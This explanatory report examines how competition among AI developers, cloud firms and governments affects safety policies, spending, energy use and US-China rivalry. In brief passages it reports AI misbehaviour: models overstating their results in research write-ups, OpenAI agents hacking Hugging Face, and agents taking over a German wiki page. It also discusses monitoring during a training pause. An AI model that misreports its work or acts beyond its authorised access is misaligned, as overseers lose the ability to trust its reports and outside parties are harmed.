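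The evidence of harm follows almost the opposite order. It is strongest for petrol prices and Freelancer.com, where researchers studied real markets and found that petrol margins rose and proposals became a less useful signal. The evidence for the effects on able workers and the increase in deception comes from simulations. For publishing, the most reliable figures are counts of submissions, and the claim that good papers wait longer is based on statements by the people who run the archive.

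arXiv could test that claim by publishing how long accepted papers waited each month since 2016, along with the share that moderators rejected. If waiting times for good papers had grown with the number of submissions, this would be direct evidence that the moderators had fallen behind. If they had barely changed, most of the growth might be harmless or even welcome.

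## Does competition between AI companies weaken their safety practices?

The shops, advertisers and researchers in these contests mostly rent their AI from a few companies, which are themselves racing to build the most capable models. Haste in this race could do a different kind of harm, because a company that skimps on testing to stay ahead might release a model that helps criminals, or lose control of one during training.

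The pace of model releases is fast. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Google had released four of its smaller, cheaper Flash models in 106 days that year. In the autumn, Google released four models in seven weeks, about twice that rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, wrote in November that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence".

The number of releases is a poor guide to progress, because many are small improvements. Google's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June and still hadn't appeared in September, which led Meta's chief AI officer to post "gemini who?" on X. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a better measure, which estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that AI completes half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the figures as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes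 in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026.

Tests are having trouble keeping up with AI models. In June, METR (2026) did not consider its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a "robust measurement". In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) describes the same problem in biology, where laboratory studies of what its models can do take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. This uneven acceleration can happen even if no company weakens its safety practices.

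### AI that helps to build AI

AI development is the only contest here in which the product speeds up its own development, because a model that writes good code helps its makers build its successor. A faster trading program doesn't help anyone lay the next cable, and pricing software doesn't design better pricing software.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, before June 2026, the company's coding agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, or about three quarters of all hours, though an hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. People still did nearly all the high-level planning and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to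 eight hours.

More work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. In a small trial described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. If such work takes up half the time needed to develop a new model, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of only 29%. Much of the other half may be spent waiting for experiments to finish, a delay that OpenAI expects to matter more as AI removes others.

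Small gains could still add up. Suppose a company needs a year to develop a model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by 10%. Ten models would then take about six and a half years instead of ten. The gains would stop if the company ran out of steps that AI could shorten.

AI is much worse at coming up with new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

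One technique is a narrow test, and a model might do better at inventing something else. But METR also concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. According to FutureSearch, Google lists its later model, Gemini 4 Argon, as below both of the company's thresholds for automating such research. For now, AI seems to speed up the labour in AI research more than the invention. The overstated results are also a safety concern, because companies may come to rely on AI to judge whether a new model is dangerous.

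### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading companies have written policies that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions they would then take. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. By mid-2025, all three had left themselves some room to take weaker precautions if a rival did.

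In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

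In a footnote to its May 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without proper ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

This argument is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless rival already creates a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the danger is that terrorists will use an unguarded model to make a weapon, they need only one such model, so a second adds little risk. But if the danger is that each company might separately lose control of its own AI, a second, equally careless company raises the chance to 19%.

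The same May 2025 policy made a stronger promise. If a new model needed better protection against theft than Anthropic could provide, the company would stop training equally or more capable models until the protection was in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

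In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a possible race to the bottom.

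Anthropic also had other reasons to rewrite its policy. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, and the US government had become less interested in safety rules. Some of the security measures Anthropic would eventually need may also be impossible for any company at present, so the policy would need rewriting even if Anthropic had no competitors. But without competitors, Anthropic could wait until the measures became possible, so competition is still an important part of the explanation.

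Under the new policy, if Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained or until the lead disappears. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors can make such a case and it can't yet. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's promises.

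### Changes with other causes, and changes that are hard to judge

Some revisions have little to do with rivals. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In July Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research because the old wording was hard to apply. For example, it was unclear whether AI had passed the threshold if it greatly sped up research but something else slowed down, so that overall progress stayed steady.

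Anthropic's May 2025 policy is harder to judge. It narrowed the required defences against theft, which no longer had to stop sophisticated employees who turned against the company. Anthropic put these defences in place the same month, which might suggest that it relaxed the requirement in order to meet it. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards. That could well be right, but outsiders can't tell how much the wish to release a product influenced the decision.

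The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI has greatly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. If software can do in a day what used to take testers a month, a shorter review may be just as good. But some problems appear only after people have used a model for a long time, and a company in a hurry may never find them. Fortune (2025) also reported a complaint that OpenAI had made disinformation tests voluntary.

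AI companies have sometimes published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. Competition is a plausible cause in both cases, since holding back a model until its report is ready gives rivals more time. But a late or missing report doesn't show that the testing was poor, and neither case is known to have caused serious harm.

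### A pause in the middle of the race

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI slowed down, although a simple account of racing would have predicted the opposite. Its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 7 August, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

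OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, models learn from how well they do at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. Its new monitoring required extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

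This is good evidence that a written policy can restrain a company even in fierce competition. But OpenAI learned that its existing monitoring covered too little only after a real break-in, and the restrictions slowed the company less than one might expect. In the week after 7 August, the computing power used for training Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed.

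### Why close races are the most dangerous

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) is a well-known model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s; otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

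If the AI is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. The teams don't mind who wins if e = 0, while at e = 1 each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so it gains des/μ. But it already had an even chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe, which costs it d/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

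s = μ/(2e).

With n teams the formula becomes μ/(ne), and in either case safety can't exceed 1.

If both teams know that one is ahead by Δ, the weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The weaker team therefore won't try to overtake as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1.

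For two teams and μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Knowing more about one another makes the teams less safe. When e = 1, a leader that knows it is 0.9 ahead takes a 10% risk, but one that knows it is 0.1 ahead takes a 90% risk. Small leads are more common than large ones. Adding competitors also makes disaster more likely. With five teams that know nothing and e = 1, the chance rises from 50% to 80%.

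The model has one race with one winner and leaves out customers, courts and any chance to recover from a mistake, so its percentages are no guide to real risks. But its result about information is worth taking seriously, because AI companies can see from public rankings every few weeks how close they are. The model also suggests that Anthropic's promises don't cover the worst case. Anthropic commits to delay when it is well ahead or when its rivals are careful, but the model predicts the least safety when rivals are close and don't trust each other.

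Information about rivals' precautions is different from information about their capabilities. If companies could check that their competitors were being careful, they could hold back together, as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can when they detect cheating quickly. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works this way, though the company admits it often won't have enough information to know whether the promise applies. Some disclosures provide both kinds of information. OpenAI's figures on its coding agents help the public judge the danger, but they also show competitors how fast OpenAI is moving.

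### What experts expect

In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the following five years. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that competition would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments did nothing new about AI risks, and at about 7% with practical, cost-effective precautions.

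A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an expert who gave a high figure may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. The category also includes racing between states, so the estimate isn't only about companies. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

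The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the ratings for competition may overrepresent people who already thought it was dangerous. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition wasn't among the five most common choices. The survey is good evidence that many specialists are worried and think fairly ordinary measures would help, but it can't show that competition has already made any company less careful.

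A low safety grade can't show that competition weakens a company's safety practices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports an index from the summer of 2025 in which the highest grade for plans to manage extreme risks from future AI was Anthropic's D. xAI and Meta failed. The companies might have done just as badly in a slower industry, because nobody yet knows how to control AI systems that would pose such risks.

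*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers that weren't listed at the time, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both written about this risk in their safety policies.

### Can competition make AI safer?

Companies also copy one another's precautions. Anthropic hoped its 2023 safety policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies soon afterwards. Some companies have since adopted filters like Anthropic's that block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic thinks the voluntary policies helped to shape those rules. Anthropic's current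 policy commits it to seriously try to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and costs about the same, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

AI companies are most likely to copy each other's safety precautions when those precautions are cheap. A filter that costs little and protects a company's reputation will spread quickly, but monitoring that uses an extra 20% of computing power puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go without it. Companies might solve this problem by agreeing to adopt the monitoring together, though antitrust law could complicate any agreement to slow down.

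Customers also give AI companies a reason to be careful. A business that lets an AI agent work on its accounts for a day wants one that won't delete them, and it may pay more for a model that needs less supervision. But customers have little reason to pay for the safety of outsiders. A law firm, for example, gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a virus with the same model.

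AI companies also publish some of their failures, which can help rivals avoid the same mistakes. OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face incident and explained which parts of its research weren't properly monitored. But that September, evidence emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the takeover.

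## How much money, energy and material does the competition use?

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are warehouses full of computers, and they are spending heavily to build more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, much of which now goes on AI. The four spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they had planned in January. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

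The companies used to pay for this easily out of their earnings. But their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta.

### Arms race or ordinary investment?

High spending alone doesn't make the competition an arms race. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and earns $12 billion from people who had never paid for AI before. The investment is worthwhile whatever its rivals do. Now suppose it earns the $12 billion by taking customers from a rival. The rival has to build its own $10 billion data centre to win them back, so the two companies spend $20 billion to share the customers they started with.

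Some executives have said that investing too little in AI is a bigger risk than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. This may be sensible for each company, because it can slow down later if it builds too much but may never catch up if it builds too little. But if they all reason this way, they will probably build too much in total.

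But the market is also growing quickly. According to the IEA, AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also found strong demand in the October results. The new machines are being used, and Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion only because its suppliers delivered capacity late.

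Some of this revenue comes from other AI companies, which makes it weaker evidence of demand. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money renting the cloud company's computers, both can report growth without any new customers. The spending would look more like ordinary investment if outside customers kept the data centres busy at prices that covered the centres' full cost.

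The spending looks most like an arms race where supplies are short. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and the IEA cites analysts who think current production can support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. When companies bid against one another for a fixed supply, they mostly raise the price. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Making the fast kind also takes three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory, so people who buy phones and laptops may pay more.

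Developers are also competing for connections to the electricity grid. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The state has never used more than 85 gigawatts at one time. Many of these projects will never be built, but grid operators have to study them anyway. Several operators now ask for larger deposits or connect whoever is ready first, which makes an early application for a doubtful project less valuable. Proposals to make speed less valuable on stock exchanges take a similar approach.

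If the companies do build too much, the public may not get much lasting benefit. Telephone companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt, but the cable carried cheap internet traffic for years. By contrast, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in its latest quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last about six years. The buildings and power connections would last longer.

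### How a fall in AI shares could hurt other people

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. These companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Many of these commitments are leases and guarantees that don't appear on the companies' balance sheets, so lenders can't easily tell whether the companies could pay if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

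A fall in AI share prices could affect people who own no AI shares, through investors who have borrowed money. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI shares and $100 million of government bonds, and has borrowed $150 million to buy them. The remaining $50 million is its own money, and its lenders let it borrow up to three times that. If the shares fall by 30%, the fund has only $20 million of its own left and can borrow only $60 million. It must quickly repay $90 million, which is more than the $70 million its shares are now worth, so it has to sell some of the bonds too. If many funds do this at once, bond prices fall, governments have to pay more to borrow, and mortgage rates may rise too.

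The Bank thinks this could happen in a severe shock, but recent experience is somewhat reassuring. In one week in November, companies on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in value. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but the damage to other markets was limited and prices partly recovered.

A fall in AI shares could also hurt workers. AI investment has supported growth around the world, and builders and equipment makers would lose work if it stopped suddenly. In July, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce Britain's national income, according to MoneyAM.

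The Bank suggests that AI companies want so much capital that they may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make borrowing more expensive for people outside the industry even without a crash. War in the Middle East and government debts have also raised borrowing costs, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI.

### Electricity and climate targets

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by those built mainly for AI grew 50%. The International Energy Agency expects the total to reach about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. It also expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2% of all emissions from electricity.

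Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but their growth is concentrated in a few places. They accounted for about half of the increase in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. In some regions they already use 20 to 30% of the electricity.

Data centres can raise or lower their neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and delivers 10 terawatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. If data centres use another 2 terawatt-hours and the grid has spare capacity, the same cost is spread over more electricity and the price falls to 8.3 cents. If the grid needs new lines and power stations that cost $400 million a year, the price rises to 11.7 cents, unless regulators make the data centres pay for them. Data centres can be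 built faster than power lines, which is another case of uneven acceleration, and in many places the wait for a grid connection can last five to ten years. Nobody knows exactly how much power the data centres will use, which makes it harder to plan the grid.

Some developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. These plants don't necessarily save time, since a new gas turbine can take about five years to arrive. Developers' orders may also lengthen the wait for other turbine buyers.

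The AI boom has made it harder for Google and Microsoft to meet their climate targets. Google aimed for net-zero emissions by 2030, and Microsoft promised that by then it would remove more carbon than it emitted. Both still listed these goals in their 2025 reports, but Google's emissions were about 51% higher than in 2019 and Microsoft's were about 23% higher than in 2020.

Both companies' emissions come largely from the suppliers that make their chips, steel and concrete. Google's emissions from powering its data centres fell by 12% in 2024 even though the centres used 27% more electricity, because it bought more clean power. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. These contracts help pay for wind and solar farms, but data centres still need another source of power when the sun is down.

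### Why efficiency may not reduce the total

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Ten billion text queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity, even if each query used several times as much as a typical one did in 2025.

Using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as better steam engines made coal power cheaper. *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024) gives computers as a modern example. They do about a trillion times more calculation per unit of energy than the first machines did, but there are now vastly more of them.

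The total is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy each one uses. Suppose people run 100 tasks that use 1 unit each, and then efficiency doubles:

| Tasks afterwards | Energy per task | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 150 |

If the electricity needed for each task halves, total use rises only if demand more than doubles. That is less likely when electricity is a small part of the price. If it makes up a tenth of the cost of a task, halving it lowers the cost by only 5%. But many of AI's efficiency gains come from better software, which also reduces the number of chips a task needs, so the price falls much further.

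AI's total electricity use has risen even as its efficiency improved, but the Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use, is only part of the reason. People also use AI for new and more demanding work, such as generating videos or having agents complete long tasks, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply. The IEA notes that competitive pressure and users' expectations also lead companies to run larger models than a task needs.

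Greater efficiency doesn't always lead people to use more energy. In rich countries, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while income per person has grown by a quarter. This is partly because their economies moved towards services and some factories moved abroad, but better technology also helped. People who already heat their whole house won't heat it twice as much when they get a more efficient boiler.

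### The activity that AI makes profitable

Hagens worries that, apart from the electricity it uses, AI will speed up resource extraction throughout the economy. In a talk on his podcast, The Great Simplification, he connected this to the Jevons effect and to "obligatory technology", such as Schmachtenberger's plough. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) similarly argues that counts of data centres' energy use and emissions miss an important part of AI's effect on the climate.

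Oil companies use AI to find new deposits and get more out of existing ones. In 2019, ExxonMobil and Microsoft announced a partnership that they said could raise output in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra oil would add almost 8 million tonnes a year. The IEA expects annual emissions from the world's data centres to double to 350 million tonnes, which implies that they are now roughly 175 million. This one partnership could therefore add emissions equal to 4 or 5% of what all data centres now cause, and many oil companies use similar tools.

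However, this was a company's forecast, and it covered sensors and cloud computing as well as AI. Extra oil from one field also lowers the price slightly, which leads some other producers to pump less. If half the new oil replaced oil from elsewhere, the net increase in emissions would be about 4 million tonnes. Energy Humanities' *The Energized Enclosure of AI* cites a much larger estimate, that AI and other digital technologies could be worth up to $425 billion to the oil and gas industry by 2025. This is also a forecast, and some of that value could come from cutting costs without producing any more oil.

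To measure AI's effect properly, researchers would have to compare similar oil fields with and without AI, and then estimate how other producers responded. Mines are even harder to judge. KoBold Metals, a company that uses AI to search for ore, is developing a large copper deposit in Zambia, but other companies had already drilled there. Power lines and electric cars need copper, so a new mine could damage the land around it and still help to reduce emissions.

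### Which effect is larger?

The IEA has estimated, in exajoules, AI's effects on world energy use in 2035. For scale, Britain uses about 6 exajoules a year and Japan about 19.

| Effect in 2035 | Exajoules |
|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 2.5 to 6 |
| Extra demand from economic growth due to AI | 6 to 19 |
| Energy that existing uses of AI could save | about 14 |

On these figures, the economic growth that AI causes would probably use more energy than the data centres themselves, but the comparison is rough. The first row includes ordinary computing and the electricity data centres already use, which makes AI's direct effect look too large. But a gas power station burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity, which makes that effect look too small. The second row depends on forecasts of economic growth that vary enormously.

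So Hagens may well be right that AI's indirect effects are larger than its own consumption. But those effects include savings from uses such as better control of factories and buildings, which could cancel much or all of the increase. In 2025 the IEA estimated that widespread use of existing AI tools could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times what it now expects data centres to emit that year. Hagens doubted that AI would reduce emissions on balance in a 2024 episode of The Great Simplification.

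Many of the data centres are already under construction, but the savings are less certain. To achieve them, factories and power companies would have to adopt AI very widely within ten years, but they lack digital skills, data and suitable equipment. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that companies are so far building AI much faster than the energy sector is using it to cut emissions. Some of the savings would also make energy services cheaper, which would encourage people to use more of them.

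The IEA warns against adding these figures together, because some are much more reliable than others. They also contain little information about extraction in particular. Most of the extra demand would come from people having more money to spend, which is a benefit of growth as well as a drawback. Much of that demand might arise without any arms race.

Hagens's argument would be much stronger if AI made the economy grow faster than the IEA assumes. In the IEA's highest estimate, AI raises the world's income by only 3.8% by 2035. If AI raised it by 20%, and energy demand grew in the same proportion, the extra demand would be about 100 exajoules, seven times the possible savings. The effect on the climate would then depend mainly on how much of that energy came from fossil fuels. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect total demand much more than any growth due to AI.

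## Is AI speeding up rivalry between governments?

When a state builds up its forces to defend itself, its neighbours feel less safe and build up theirs, which leaves the state with more to fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can happen even if nobody wants a war. AI may make it worse, because a government's intentions are even harder to judge from its software than from its ships or tanks. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are being used to design drugs or plan air strikes.

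Governments may compete to have the most capable AI, as many people believe the United States and China are doing. Armies that already use AI may also compete to find and strike each other sooner, which leaves everyone less time to think.

### Are the United States and China in an arms race over AI?

The US and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI. In 2017 China published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The US government called its July 2025 strategy "Winning the Race", and in January 2026 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised an "AI-first" approach to war, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

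The United States has also tried to slow China down. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines that make them. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chip makers need, and most observers saw this as retaliation. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the American rules by agreeing to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue.

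China is far behind the United States in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. The site is one of the largest in China and cost about $6.4 billion, roughly what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now invest in three days. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Horinger had only about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach about 141,000 H100s by early 2028, or 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

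Comparing single sites can mislead, because a country could spread its computers over many smaller ones. China does this on a large scale through a national programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", and by 2023 it had 633 large or very large data centres, according to Hanso (2025). But those centres also need chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia can get 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets almost three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so the chips it makes provide around 200 times as much computing in total. In 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would still leave it about 100 times ahead. Huawei isn't China's only chip maker and Nvidia sells to the whole world, so the gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between the companies.

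Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" (2021) that military competition over AI is not an arms race. In an arms race, states spend unusually large and fast-growing sums on weapons because their rivals do, and military spending on AI was too small for that. That year, Georgetown University researchers estimated that China's armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, less than 1% of the official defence budget. Scharre also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship. He still thought the competition was dangerous, because armies might use systems before testing them properly and battles might become too fast for commanders to control.

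In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, since its policies mostly aim to spread practical uses of AI through the economy. American companies and politicians often say that China is in such a race and that the United States must get there first. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that this claim helps companies resist regulation, and that it could start a race by persuading China that it has to compete.

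Slightly overestimating a rival can be enough to start a race. Suppose two governments each have 100 units of computing power and want only to match each other, but each overestimates the other's total by 20%. Each builds up to 120 units in the first year, 144 in the second and almost 250 by the fifth. With accurate estimates, both would have stayed at 100. Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had far fewer long-range missiles than the politicians had claimed. Public estimates like Epoch AI's, which rely partly on satellite images, can correct such mistakes about data centres.

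Others think the contest is real, though some of the rhetoric is overheated. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. That could help Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones and let Chinese companies build competing data centres abroad. If so, China's present weakness is no reason for the United States to relax, because it is partly the result of the export controls. Hanso also quotes Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, who argues that an advantage in computing "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time".

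Both sides have a point, because they are mostly addressing different claims. The council's argument requires only that computing power is valuable and that American policy affects how much of it China gets. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the much stronger claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. That claim appears in AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which American developers feel they must press on or lose catastrophically to China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses it as "speculative science fiction". That was a reasonable objection to the story's detail, but AI has progressed so rapidly since then that it is now a poor reason to dismiss the possibility.

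### What did governments do because of the rivalry?

Actions a government wouldn't have taken without a rival are better evidence than rhetoric. The export controls clearly qualify, since they make no sense otherwise. They cost American companies sales and made Chinese companies pay more for worse chips. China responded with restrictions on metals, the clearest case of one government's move provoking another's, and these raised costs for chip makers elsewhere.

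Huawei's growth is also partly a result of the export controls. China was already trying to make its own chips before 2022, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. But Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have had far fewer customers.

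The American data centres are much weaker evidence. The companies building them mainly fear one another, and would presumably have spent most of the money even if China had no AI industry. It is also hard to say how much the rivalry has weakened American regulation. Politicians often mention China when they argue against new rules, but many of them dislike regulation in general, and the companies would have lobbied against it anyway.

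One court case shows how military competition could weaken legal checks on AI companies. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government sided with Elon Musk in a federal lawsuit over one of his data centres, and told the court that the military had used his company's AI in strikes on Iran. If courts accept such arguments, a company whose AI is useful in war may be harder to hold responsible for harm to its neighbours.

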